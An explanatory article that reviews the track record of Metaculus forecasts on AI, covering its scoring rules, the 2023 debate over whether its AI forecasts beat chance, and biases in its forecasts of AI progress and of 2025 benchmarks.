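# How accurate have Metaculus forecasts about AI been?

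## How Metaculus scores its forecasts

Metaculus is a forecasting website where anyone can register and estimate how likely future events are. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright launched it in 2015. Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* (2026) reports that users have made more than 3.2 million predictions on about 22,000 questions. The site combines the predictions on each question into one crowd forecast and keeps a public record of how the crowd forecasts turned out.

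Artificial intelligence is one of Metaculus' main subjects. According to *Less Noise, More Truth*, which describes the site's methods, one of its most-cited questions is when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work, will arrive. How much to trust such a forecast depends partly on how accurate the crowd has been on AI questions that have already resolved. Most published analyses of that record date from 2021 to 2023. Their figures differ, partly because the analysts chose different questions, crowd forecasts and moments at which to score them.

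### From individual forecasts to a crowd forecast

A binary question has a yes-or-no answer, and a user forecasts it with a single probability. On numeric and date questions, together known as continuous questions, the user spreads probability over a range of possible answers. That range can be open-ended. Metaculus gives the example of a question about when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster would fly, which resolved as later than March 29, 2022, the last date on its scale.

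A forecast stands until the user changes or withdraws it, so a question that has been open for a year can have both recent and outdated forecasts. By default, the site now withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's life unless the user confirms it. The Community Prediction, the site's main crowd forecast, therefore gives recent forecasts more weight. Metaculus takes each user's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, and gives forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n. With 100 forecasters, the 81st forecast gets about 37% as much weight as the newest (e^9 versus e^10). On a question with N forecasters, roughly √N users have to forecast or update before the Community Prediction moves much, or about ten users in this example.

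For binary questions, the Community Prediction is the weighted median of users' forecasts. For numeric questions, Metaculus averages users' probability distributions. The weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not on their age in days, as a Metaculus employee explains in *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*, so the prediction on a question that few people revisit can reflect old opinions for a long time.

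Metaculus launched a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, in June 2017. It gave more weight to users with a good past record and then pushed the result towards 0 or 1, a step called extremizing, on the theory that pooled forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. Its advantage over the Community Prediction varied widely. In February 2018, Metaculus' *Track record improvements* reported that the Metaculus Prediction's Brier score (an error measure, explained below) had been 33% lower than the community's over the previous six months. For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus gives nearly equal scores of 0.107 for the Metaculus Prediction and 0.108 for the Community Prediction.

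Metaculus deprecated the second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, in November 2024, and its record now appears only in the Aggregation Explorer tool. Several older analyses report both aggregates, but a good score for the Metaculus Prediction is at best indirect evidence about the Community Prediction, the number people quote today.

Both aggregates leave out bots by default. Metaculus also runs FutureEval, a benchmark that measures forecasts made by AI rather than forecasts about AI.

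### Resolution

Metaculus scores a forecast only after it resolves the question, meaning it settles the answer under the criteria in the question's text. It resolves a question as ambiguous when the facts remain unclear, and since April 2023 it has annulled questions whose wording didn't cover what happened. Forecasts on these questions receive no score. Metaculus acknowledges that good questions are harder to write about the more distant future, so long-range questions probably go unscored more often than short-range ones.

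### The scoring rules

The usual measure for binary questions is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who knows every outcome scores 0. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, and someone who picks probabilities at random scores about 0.33 on average.

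Metaculus scores its users with the log score:

log score = ln(p)

In this formula p is the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever did happen. A perfect forecast scores 0 and all others score below 0, so higher is better. (Since November 2023 users have mostly seen rescaled versions, such as the Baseline score, on which a 50% forecast earns 0 and a perfect one earns 100.)

The log score penalizes overconfident forecasts near 0% or 100% much more than the Brier score does. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* compares forecasts of 99% and 99.9%. On the log score, the 99.9% forecast scores 0.009 higher than the 99% forecast if the event happens and 2.3 lower if it does not. If the event does not happen, its Brier score is only slightly worse, at 0.998 instead of 0.980. Metaculus prefers the log score because it wants good forecasts of unlikely events with large consequences.

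On a continuous question the log score is the logarithm of the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true answer. Only that one point counts, so a forecaster whose curve peaks just beside the answer gets no credit for having been close. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the whole curve:

CRPS = ∫₀¹ (F(x) − H(x))² dx

After rescaling, the possible answers range from 0 to 1. F(x) is the forecast probability that the answer is x or less, and H(x) is 0 when x is below the true answer and 1 otherwise. The score equals the average Brier score across all yes-or-no questions of the form "will the answer be at most x?" Lower scores are again better.

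A flat forecast, which treats all answers as equally likely, has a CRPS of 0.083 if the answer falls in the middle of the range and 0.333 if it falls at either end. The benchmark of 0.25 for knowing nothing on binary questions therefore does not apply to continuous questions, and an analyst has to calculate the flat forecast's score for each set of questions.

The choice between CRPS and log score can also change which forecast looks better. The worst possible CRPS is 1, while the log score has no lower limit in principle, though Metaculus adds a thin uniform layer to every curve to prevent extreme values. A few narrow ranges that miss badly can therefore pull down an average log score while worsening an average CRPS only modestly. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, a May 2023 analysis by Metaculus researchers Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred, used CRPS for continuous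 questions. In the discussion below it, Mühlbacher's side attributed a disagreement between the two measures mainly to this difference in how they treat overconfidence.

All of these are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who exaggerates to 90% can expect a worse score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as a forecaster who says 50%.

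A Brier score is hard to interpret on its own because it depends partly on how hard the questions are. The forecaster who scored 0.21 was perfectly calibrated, since events they gave a 70% chance happened 70% of the time. If a second forecaster answers easier questions, on which the evidence justifies a forecast of 90%, and 90% of those events happen, their expected score is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. That is less than half the first forecaster's score, although both are perfectly calibrated. In general, a perfectly calibrated forecast of p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 50%.

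When one category of questions has a worse Brier score than another, as AI questions did in 2023 with a Community Prediction score of 0.207, the forecasting may have been weaker, the questions harder, or both. The Brier score alone cannot distinguish these causes, so it helps to compare forecasters on the same questions and examine the kinds of errors they made.

### Calibration, overconfidence and directional bias

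Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of 100 events and 70 of them happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. Calibration does not require much knowledge. Someone who gives 50% to each of 100 events, half of which happen, is perfectly calibrated, but these forecasts don't help predict which half will happen.

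A forecaster is overconfident when their probabilities are too close to 0 or 1, or their ranges are too narrow. Suppose a forecaster assigns a 95% probability to each of 100 events, of which 80 happen, and a 5% probability to each of another 100, of which 20 happen. The forecaster is overconfident in both groups. But the forecasts are neither too high nor too low on average, because they average 50% and half of the 200 events happen.

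Directional bias is a consistent tendency to err in one direction. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 50 AI milestones a 60% chance of arriving by a certain date. The forecaster expects 30 to arrive, so if only 20 do, progress was slower than the forecasts implied. If 40 do, the bias is in the opposite direction. The Brier score is 0.28 in the first case and 0.20 in the second, but a reader cannot tell from either score alone which way the forecaster erred.

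Forecasts on date questions can be both overconfident and biased in one direction. If a forecaster's ranges are narrow and the true dates fall outside them equally often on either side, the forecaster is overconfident but not biased toward early or late dates. If nearly all the misses fall after the range, the forecaster was both too sure and too early. Widening the ranges around the same central date could fix the overconfidence, but that date would still be too early.

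### Evaluation time

The Community Prediction changes throughout a question's life, so somebody has to decide which version to score. One option is the forecast at resolution. Another is a time-weighted average, in which each forecast counts in proportion to how long it stood:

average score = 1/(t₁ − t₀) × ∫ S(Pₜ, o) dt

Here t₀ is when the first forecast is made, t₁ is when the question closes, and S(Pₜ, o) is the score of the forecast in effect at time t.

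Suppose a question on whether a company will release a certain AI model is open for 100 days. The crowd forecasts 60% for the first 90 days, then 99% for the last ten, after the company announces the release. The Brier score at resolution is 0.0001, which looks like near-perfect foresight. The average over all 100 days is 0.144, which is a much better guide for somebody who consulted the forecast on an ordinary day.

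The effect on the real record is large. In March 2023 the site-wide Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.126 on Metaculus' track-record page with the setting "all times." The page's default setting, which scored forecasts at resolution, gave about 0.092 for the same period. Nothing about the forecasts had changed. Figures from around the same time for fixed intervals before resolution show where the difference comes from:

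| Time before resolution | Binary questions | Community Prediction, mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 1,710 | 0.092 |
| 1 month | 1,463 | 0.112 |
| 6 months | 777 | 0.127 |
| 1 year | 334 | 0.145 |
| 3 years | 57 | 0.133 |
| 5 years | 8 | 0.278 |

The crowd's error is more than 50% higher one year before resolution than at resolution. The figures for earlier forecasts come from few questions, and the five-year figure from almost none. The rows also cover different sets of questions, because only questions that were open for at least a year can have a score from a year before resolution. Metaculus questions that stay open longer resolve "yes" somewhat less often, which makes a low Brier score easier to get. The table may therefore understate how much harder it is to forecast further ahead.

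Several analysts have preferred to score forecasts at a fixed early point in a question's life. *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information* includes scores at 10% of a question's lifetime. Charles Dillon, in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (2021), used the 25% mark, to avoid forecasts made after the answer had become obvious and to count each question once. Early scoring is a harder test because forecasters have seen less of the relevant news. There are also fewer forecasters at that point. At Dillon's 25% mark, the median question on Metaculus' AI subdomain had 12 predictions, compared with 39 for the other questions in his sample.

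Forecasts made at the same percentage of a question's lifetime can look ahead by very different amounts of time. At the 25% mark, a four-month question has three months left and a twenty-year question has fifteen years left. If most of the resolved questions were short, an average at that mark can consist almost entirely of short-range forecasts.

Since 2018 visitors have been able to filter the track-record page by date and category, but Metaculus' more recent descriptions of its accuracy contain few scores of this kind. Its general FAQ still gives the Brier scores for 2021, without specifying an evaluation time. *Less Noise, More Truth* describes the Community Prediction as well calibrated, with events given a 70% chance happening roughly 70% of the time, but includes no site-wide or AI-specific Brier score. It also reports that the Community Prediction finished in the 99.5th percentile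 of the 2023 ACX forecasting tournament and the 97.7th percentile in 2024. Those rankings compare the crowd with other entrants on the same questions, which controls for question difficulty. They are strong evidence that the crowd beats most individuals, but they don't show how large its errors are on any particular subject.

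## Do the AI forecasts beat chance?

In spring 2023, a dispute began over whether the crowd's AI forecasts were better than chance. In March, the analyst Vasco Grilo reported that the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.237 on binary questions in Metaculus' "artificial intelligence" category, averaged over each question's lifetime. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, so Grilo concluded that the crowd's forecasts in this category were close to random, although its score across all subjects was 0.126. The Metaculus Prediction, an aggregate that gave more weight to users with good records, scored a much better 0.168 in the AI category.

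Grilo took these scores from the track-record page, but also recalculated the Community Prediction's score from the forecast histories and got 0.230. About 36.5% of the category's binary questions had resolved "yes." Forecasting 36.5% on every question would have scored 0.232, about the same as the crowd. The comparison is a little unfair because no forecaster could have known that share beforehand, but the crowd's advantage over simple rules was clearly small.

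The Community Prediction did worse further from resolution. It scored 0.198 at resolution, 0.240 six months earlier and 0.254 a year earlier, and the last of these is slightly worse than always saying 50%. But only 13 AI questions had a one-year score, compared with 46 at resolution. The Metaculus Prediction's one-year score on the same 13 questions was 0.107, better than its 0.128 at resolution. Forecasters don't know more a year ahead than on the day, so this improvement probably comes from the change in questions. That change may also explain part of the Community Prediction's decline.

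Grilo also looked for traits associated with poor accuracy, including how much a forecast moved. Grilo measured movement as the sum of the forecast's squared changes over the second half of the question's life, so a jump from 50% to 80% adds 0.09. Across 1,374 questions on all subjects, forecasts that moved more tended to have worse Brier scores (a correlation of 0.26). In the AI category the correlation was 0.28, but it was based on only 33 questions and was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

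A related measure, the movement in a forecast minus the fall in its uncertainty, did correlate significantly with the Brier score on AI questions (r = 0.36, p = 0.04). The uncertainty of a forecast q is q(1 − q), and for someone who updates rationally, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. But Grilo tested 17 measures on these questions, and about one would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

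Grilo found it surprising that more updating was correlated with worse accuracy. Commenters replied that questions with more updating may be harder. If an unexpected announcement moves the crowd from 20% to 90%, the question gets a high movement score and its earlier forecasts get bad Brier scores, even if everyone updated sensibly. Grilo agreed that this was plausible, so the correlation is weak evidence that forecasters updated badly.

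Guy Raveh raised the same doubts about AGI on March 24, in the discussion of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, writing that the site's AGI forecasts "aren't more reliable than chance." Gabriel Mukobi asked what chance would mean for such a question, since spreading the probability evenly over all future years would obviously be worse than the crowd's forecast. For binary questions, chance usually means a forecast of 50%, which is easy to beat if most questions resolve the same way.

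### Comparison with past base rates

In April, Grilo (2023), in *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors*, tried a standard that uses a little information. For each binary question, a simple rule looked at earlier questions that shared a category with it and forecast

p = (1 + number resolved "yes") / (2 + number resolved)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. If three of eight earlier questions had resolved "yes," the rule gives 4/10, or 40%. With no earlier questions it gives 50%, and as more questions resolve it approaches the share that resolved "yes." The forecast then stays fixed while the question is open.

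On AI questions the rule scored 0.248, almost the same as always forecasting 50%. Over the questions' whole lives, the Community Prediction scored 0.210 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.160. They still beat the rule when scored 10% of the way through, at 0.226 and 0.182. Grilo also tried a version of the rule in which the forecast moved steadily towards 0 or 1 as the question neared its close, but it did worse, at 0.285.

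Grilo applied the rule to 56 questions but took Metaculus' scores for 64. If the 56 are among the 64, this difference can't reverse the result. Even if the Community Prediction had been perfect on the other eight, its average on the 56 would have been 0.240, still a little better than the rule's 0.248.

A bigger weakness is that the rule forecast poorly. Across all subjects it scored 0.247. A constant forecast of 34%, the share of questions in Grilo's study that resolved "yes," would have scored 0.224. The rule often had few earlier questions to learn from, so its forecasts were noisy. It did better than usual in two AI categories with seven questions each, where it beat the Community Prediction, scoring 0.144 against 0.203 in one and 0.200 against 0.219 in the other.

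Grilo also calculated that a forecaster would get a Brier score of 0.210 by putting 54.2% on the correct answer every time. The equivalent probability is 60% for the Metaculus Prediction's 0.160 and 64.4% for the Community Prediction across all subjects. Grilo thought that replacing 50% with 54.2% would rarely change a decision, but noted that the gain on individual questions can be much larger than the average gain.

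*Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023), a post in the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, brought the result to a wider audience and presented it as an answer to people who think AI is impossible to predict. The post compared 0.160 with 0.248, but 0.160 is the score of the Metaculus Prediction, which Metaculus has since dropped. The Community Prediction scored 0.210, a 15% improvement over the rule's 0.248. Across all subjects, it improved on the rule by 49%.

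### Metaculus' reply

At the end of May, Metaculus published an analysis by Mühlbacher, Scoblic and Aldred, partly to rebut the claim that its AI forecasts were "near chance." The analysis covered 64 binary and 88 continuous questions from four overlapping AI categories. On the binary questions, the Community Prediction scored 0.207 and the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.182.

They objected that the figure of 0.237 came from "only a small subset" of the site's AI questions. This is true if continuous questions are counted, but a Brier score can't cover those. The category that Grilo first examined held 46 of the 64 binary questions. Grilo's April figures imply that the Community Prediction scored about 0.15 on the other 18, so adding them improved the average considerably. The broader set is the better guide to AI questions in general, but the result in the largest category is still weak.

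Mühlbacher and his colleagues also argued that 0.207 is a respectable score for hard questions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would do worse than that on any question whose probability lies between about 30% and 70%. They supported this with a simulation, which worked as follows:

1. Take each question's average Community Prediction and assume that it is the true probability of a "yes."
2. Draw a random outcome for each of the 64 questions from these probabilities.
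3. Calculate the crowd's Brier score on the made-up outcomes, and repeat many times.

The score was worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the runs, even though the simulated crowd was perfectly calibrated by construction, so the real score doesn't prove poor calibration. The analysts also drew 50% confidence intervals around how often events actually happened at each forecast level. About half of the intervals included perfect calibration, roughly what one would expect from a well-calibrated crowd.

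Metaculus concluded from this simulation that the Community Prediction could not be described as near chance. That doesn't follow, because a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still do no better than chance. In more than three quarters of the runs, the simulated calibrated crowd also beat the real one, which is consistent with bad luck but also with some overconfidence. It is hard to tell the two apart with only 64 questions, as the analysts partly acknowledged when they wrote that they did not claim perfect calibration.

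Their evidence on continuous questions was stronger. The Community Prediction had a CRPS of 0.096 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.103, compared with 0.172 for a flat forecast. The analysts repeatedly resampled the resolved questions to see how much luck could change the average. The Community Prediction did no better than the flat forecast in fewer than 0.1% of the samples.

A flat forecast is a weak baseline, though. The question writer chooses the range, and if it is wide, almost any forecaster can do better by ignoring the extremes. A simple extrapolation of past trends would be a harder test, but neither Grilo nor Metaculus included one. The margin was also smaller on the log score, where *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found that the Metaculus Prediction only narrowly beat a flat forecast.

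A commenter said Metaculus had an obvious conflict of interest in grading itself and asked whether the data and analysis could be downloaded. They were told that the data was available through the site's public interface and were offered the code. Grilo's April scores aren't an independent check, because they came from Metaculus' own track-record page. The March recalculation from forecast histories is closer to an independent check, and it gave 0.230, near the page's 0.237.

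### How much the answer depends on the analyst's choices

| Analysis (2023) | Questions | Evaluation time | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grilo, March | Binary, "artificial intelligence" category | Whole life | 0.237 | 0.168 | 0.25 (always 50%) |
| Grilo, April | 64 binary, all AI categories | Whole life | 0.210 | 0.160 | 0.248 (base-rate rule) |
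| Grilo, April | 64 binary, all AI categories | 10% of life | 0.226 | 0.182 | 0.248 (base-rate rule) |
| Metaculus, May | 64 binary, four AI categories | Whole life | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.25 (always 50%) |
| Metaculus, May | 88 continuous, four AI categories | Whole life | 0.096 (CRPS) | 0.103 (CRPS) | 0.172 (flat forecast) |

Grilo and Metaculus reported different whole-life scores for the Metaculus Prediction on 64 binary questions (0.160 and 0.182, respectively), and neither explained the difference. Metaculus's figure equals Grilo's score at 10% of the questions' lives, but this is probably a coincidence, because Metaculus describes its scores as averages over time, and its figure for the Community Prediction is close to Grilo's whole-life figure, not the one at 10%.

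On either figure, the choice of aggregate matters roughly as much as the choice of category, or more. Including all categories instead of just the one improved the Community Prediction's score by about 0.03, and switching to the Metaculus Prediction on that broader set improved the score by a further 0.025 to 0.05. Both aggregates used forecasts from the same users, so if the Metaculus Prediction's lead was more than luck, the median missed some of the information in those forecasts. In that case, the Community Prediction's error can't all be due to AI questions being inherently harder than others, as Metaculus suspects they are.

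The advantage did not carry over to continuous questions, where the Metaculus Prediction did slightly worse. In discussing the results, Metaculus said the Community Prediction was overconfident on the worst-performing continuous AI questions. The Metaculus Prediction's extremizing made those errors larger.

Always guessing 50% is an easy baseline to beat on Metaculus, because most questions there resolve "no." Metaculus puts the share at 70% for the questions in its main feed. Someone who always said 30% on such questions would score 0.21, about the same as the Community Prediction on AI. The AI category in Grilo's March data had somewhat more "yes" outcomes, and the equivalent score there was 0.232. The Community Prediction's 0.207 on the broader set would beat that, but by less than it beats the 0.25 from always guessing 50%.

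Small sample size limits all of these comparisons. Suppose the crowd had forecast 95% on three questions that resolved yes. If those three had resolved no instead, its average score over 64 questions would have risen from 0.207 to 0.249, erasing almost all of its advantage over a constant 50% forecast. One model release can also settle several AI questions at once, so the outcomes are probably not independent, which leaves more room for luck.

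The Community Prediction probably beat chance on binary AI questions, but by a small and uncertain margin. The evidence is stronger for the Metaculus Prediction and for continuous questions. Prieto, summarizing the dispute from outside in July 2023, accepted that forecasts on both types of question had done significantly better than chance, but added that the AI scores were worse than the site's average.

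### Scores published since 2024

More recent gradings cover far more questions, but most assess Metaculus as a whole or combine AI with other subjects. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examined 568 binary questions, on all topics, that resolved between 2019 and 2025. The Community Prediction scored 0.084, while three language models that answered the same questions scored between 0.161 and 0.183. The models may have seen some of the answers in training. Without the questions where that seemed likely, the crowd scored 0.100 and the best model 0.212. The crowd clearly knew things that a well-read forecaster without current news did not. The 0.084 is directly comparable with the AI scores from 2023 only if the forecasts come from similar points in the questions' lives.

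*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) compared an AI forecasting system with human crowds, averaging the crowd's scores over several dates while each question was open. Across five platforms together, the crowd scored 0.114 on science and technology questions, better than its 0.149 on all subjects. Metaculus' crowd alone scored 0.104 on all subjects. So if AI questions are unusually hard, technology questions in general may not be. But AI is only one part of the science and technology category, and the paper warns against strong conclusions from its smaller groups of questions.

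Another approach is to compare platforms on the same questions. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond* calls comparing track records "a challenge with no standard solution." One problem is that platforms rarely word their questions identically. A pseudonymous developer has tried to solve this by matching questions by hand for the website Brier.fyi. The project's documentation, wasabipesto's *themis* (2023), treats two questions as equivalent if differences in wording would change the probability by no more than 1%.

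By about mid-2025, wasabipesto's *Calibration City* had linked 931 markets from Metaculus and the prediction markets Kalshi, Manifold and Polymarket. Its progress report found no clear winner across all topics. Kalshi led by a few percent overall, and Metaculus did best on scientific topics. The report gives no separate result for AI. The science result is mildly encouraging for Metaculus, but a platform can outperform its rivals on a subject and still forecast it poorly.

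Some newer work grades AI forecasts specifically, but Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, for example, uses answers to a survey by the AI Digest, not Metaculus forecasts. The scores from 2023 are still the most detailed ones for the Community Prediction on AI alone.

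## Did forecasters expect AI progress too early or too late?

To tell whether the crowd expected AI progress too early or too late, an analyst has to compare the progress the forecasts implied with the progress that happened, because these scores don't measure the direction of errors. Charles Dillon made this comparison for Rethink Priorities, a research organization, in July 2021, and Prieto made it for the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, in July 2023. They found errors in opposite directions, depending on the kind of question.

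### Binary and numeric questions up to 2021

Dillon collected 259 AI questions from Metaculus, of which 64 had resolved and had some bearing on the speed of AI progress. On 41 of these, users forecast whether a development would occur by a given date. Dillon took the Community Prediction a quarter of the way through each question's life and added up the probabilities, which gives the number of developments the crowd expected. The total was about 17.5, but only 11 happened.

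If the forecasts had been right and the questions independent, there would have been a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer developments. But outcomes on AI questions tend to be correlated, which makes a shortfall this large more likely. Dillon also repeated the calculation with the 25th percentile of users' forecasts on each question. These more skeptical forecasts gave an expected 13.7 developments and a 25% chance of 11 or fewer. Dillon considered this weak evidence that the crowd expected progress too early. The evidence is also limited to the near future, since all the questions had horizons of less than a year, with a median of 77 days.

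The crowd's Brier score gave no hint of a problem. It was 0.2027, while a perfectly calibrated crowd making the same forecasts could have expected 0.2032. Both findings can hold because forecasts that are too high don't always lead to a worse score. If the crowd says 70% and "yes" comes up less often than that, its score suffers. If it says 30% and "yes" comes up less often than that, its score improves, because it already considered "no" the likelier answer. The gap between the actual and the expected score is the average of

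(o − p)(1 − 2p)

where p is the forecast and o the outcome, as before. The second factor is positive for forecasts below 50% and negative for forecasts above it, so the two effects can cancel.

Suppose a crowd gives 20 developments a 30% chance each and another 20 a 70% chance each. It expects 6 + 14 = 20 of them to happen, but only 14 do, 3 from the first group and 11 from the second. The Brier score is 0.15 for the first group and 0.27 for the second. The average is 0.21, the same score a calibrated crowd would expect.

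Dillon's 16 numeric questions showed no lean in either direction, as eight outcomes indicated faster progress than the crowd forecast and eight indicated slower progress. But the crowd was overconfident. Only two outcomes fell within the middle 50% of its range, where about eight should have. If the ranges were calibrated and the questions independent, two or fewer would land there about 0.2% of the time.

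Both outcomes inside the range were counts of papers published on a topic in a given year, which forecasters could estimate by extending a trend. Other questions depended on more than technical progress. One was about how many machines would reach a certain speed on the Graph500 supercomputer benchmark, which depended partly on whether people would keep using the benchmark. On another, cryptocurrency miners drove up the price of graphics processors (GPUs), which pushed the result far outside the expected range. Dillon also found cases where a result fell short because apparently nobody had tried to improve it, or because developers whose system met the technical requirements had not submitted the work to a journal, as the question required.

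### Why date questions mislead

At first glance, the crowd seems to have expected progress too late on date questions. Seven of Dillon's 41 date questions had resolved. In six of those seven, the development came earlier than the crowd had forecast, and in five of the six it came before the crowd's 25th percentile date.

A date question usually resolves when the event happens, so early events resolve first. Suppose perfect forecasters give each of 40 developments a 25% chance of happening within two years. After two years, about ten will have happened, all before their 25th percentile dates. An analyst who looks only at resolved questions will wrongly conclude that the forecasts were much too late.

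Dillon corrected for this by including the unresolved questions. For all 41, Dillon checked how likely the crowd had thought it that the event would have happened by the time of the study:

| Crowd's probability that the event would have happened | Questions | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |
| 25–50% | 4 | 1 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1 |
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |

On the 11 questions with a probability of at least 25%, the forecasts implied that at least 5.75 events would happen, and four did. So the crowd, if anything, expected these events too early. The other 30 are hard to judge because "under 25%" could mean 20% or 1%.

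Even this small shortfall is doubtful. According to users' comments, one of the missing events in the bottom row may have happened without anyone resolving the question. Many other AI questions were also overdue. The person who wrote many of them told Dillon that up to 40 would resolve within weeks, but 18 months later this had not happened. Forty more questions would have enlarged Dillon's sample by over 60% and could have moved the results either way.

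Binary questions with distant deadlines have a similar problem. A question about whether something will happen before 2030 can resolve "yes" at any time, but it usually can't resolve "no" until 2030. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each of 100,000 events. The forecasts looked too low at every check until the last deadline had passed.

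Lehmann then examined 2,018 resolved binary questions on Metaculus, on all subjects. Only 35 had resolved before a deadline that was still in the future when Lehmann collected the data in August 2024. Including them raised the frequency of "yes" outcomes, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. Leaving out every question whose deadline hasn't passed, even if it has already resolved, removes the bias. Metaculus' public track record adjusts for the bias, according to Lehmann. The bias can't explain Dillon's result on binary questions, because it adds "yes" outcomes and Dillon found fewer than forecast.

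Lists of resolved forecasts can leave out questions where the crowd expected AI progress far too early. In *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad*, the Metaculus user qumeric (2022) asked when AI would win gold in the informatics olympiad, a programming contest for school students. The crowd's median was November 28, 2025, and the question resolved as February 3, 2025, almost ten months earlier. The question could have stayed open until the end of 2079. If AI had not won gold until 2040, the crowd would have been far too early, and the question would not yet appear in any list of resolved forecasts.

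### The AI Progress Tournament

Open Philanthropy commissioned the AI Progress Tournament from Metaculus in 2019. It had cash prizes and 111 questions, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had resolved unambiguously, and Prieto used them to test for bias. The study mostly covers the Metaculus Prediction, not the Community Prediction, as it stood when each question closed to new forecasts.

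Prieto measured where each outcome fell within the forecast distribution. If the forecast put 80% of its probability below the outcome, the outcome's position is 0.8, and progress was faster than the median forecast. Prieto reversed the scale on questions where a lower number meant faster progress. If forecasts are unbiased and well calibrated, the positions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Across the whole tournament, Prieto could not reject the hypothesis that they were.

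This overall result combined errors in opposite directions. AI systems improved faster than forecast on benchmarks, which are standard tests of performance, while computing power and the number of new machine-learning papers grew more slowly than forecast. Economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly lower than forecast, but the difference could be due to chance. In a regression, benchmarks differed significantly from each of the other categories (p < 0.01), although the confidence intervals for benchmarks and economic indicators overlapped a little.

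When the forecasts were too high, they were often far too high. Outcomes fell below the forecasts' 10th percentile more often than they fell between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts had been calibrated, outcomes would have fallen below the 10th percentile only a quarter as often as between the 10th and the 50th.

These results may mean that AI improves surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its practical effects lag behind. Prieto had doubts about this, because some of the other measures are weak indicators of AI progress. Many of the supercomputers in the computing questions mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the fastest have no GPUs. The number of papers over six months may depend on when conferences take place. Most of the forecasts also resolved before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released or very soon after.

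In the discussion of the study, Prieto attributed the biggest errors in the computing power forecasts to a temporary rise in GPU prices, caused by the pandemic and cryptocurrency miners. Prieto was more confident about benchmarks, and thought there was about an 80% chance that Metaculus had underestimated progress on them so far, but that forecasters had probably started to correct for this.

The forecasts were not very accurate. Their mean log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved continuous questions on Metaculus. A flat forecast scores 0. Mühlbacher objected that many tournament questions had closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual for the site, so their final forecasts had to look further ahead. Prieto agreed that this was an important caveat.

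About 70% of the tournament forecasts beat a flat forecast, which gives every outcome the same probability. That share is less modest than it may sound. Mühlbacher pointed out that even a forecast with the correct probability for each sum of two dice beats a flat forecast on only two thirds of throws.

Within the tournament, Prieto found no sign that forecasts were worse when questions took longer to resolve after closing. The 95% interval for the effect on the log score ran from −0.002 to 0.002 per unit of time. If the unit was a day, the test could have missed a loss of 0.7 points per extra year, which is as much as the tournament's average score.

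Prieto also looked at a smaller tournament of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts, held in late 2019 and early 2020. Of its 34 resolved questions, 23 were binary and 11 continuous, and neither set showed a directional bias. The binary forecasts may have been underconfident (too close to 50%). Prieto's measure of overconfidence was 0.483, where 1 is well calibrated. If that estimate is right, forecasts of 70% should have been about 85%. But the 95% interval, from 0.145 to 1.001, just includes 1. Some of these questions were probably also in Dillon's sample, so the two studies are not fully independent.

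### Forecasts for 2025

For questions that resolved from 2024 on, the evidence consists mostly of individual cases. The most useful set comes from a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most of them found the survey through the site's newsletter and its posts on X, and half of all respondents expected that machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Metaculus hosted questions on the same topics, but far fewer people forecast on them.

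The table below covers all seven numeric topics in the survey. The survey medians and outcomes come from Epoch AI's review, and the Metaculus forecasts are those on record for the same topics.

| Topic | Survey median | Metaculus, February 2025 | Metaculus, latest recorded estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 65.7% | 42.4% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 94.2% | 81.8% | 80.9% |
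| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | – | 82.6% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | – | – | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | – | – | 1.13 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | – | $29.9 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 2% | – | – | 0.625% |

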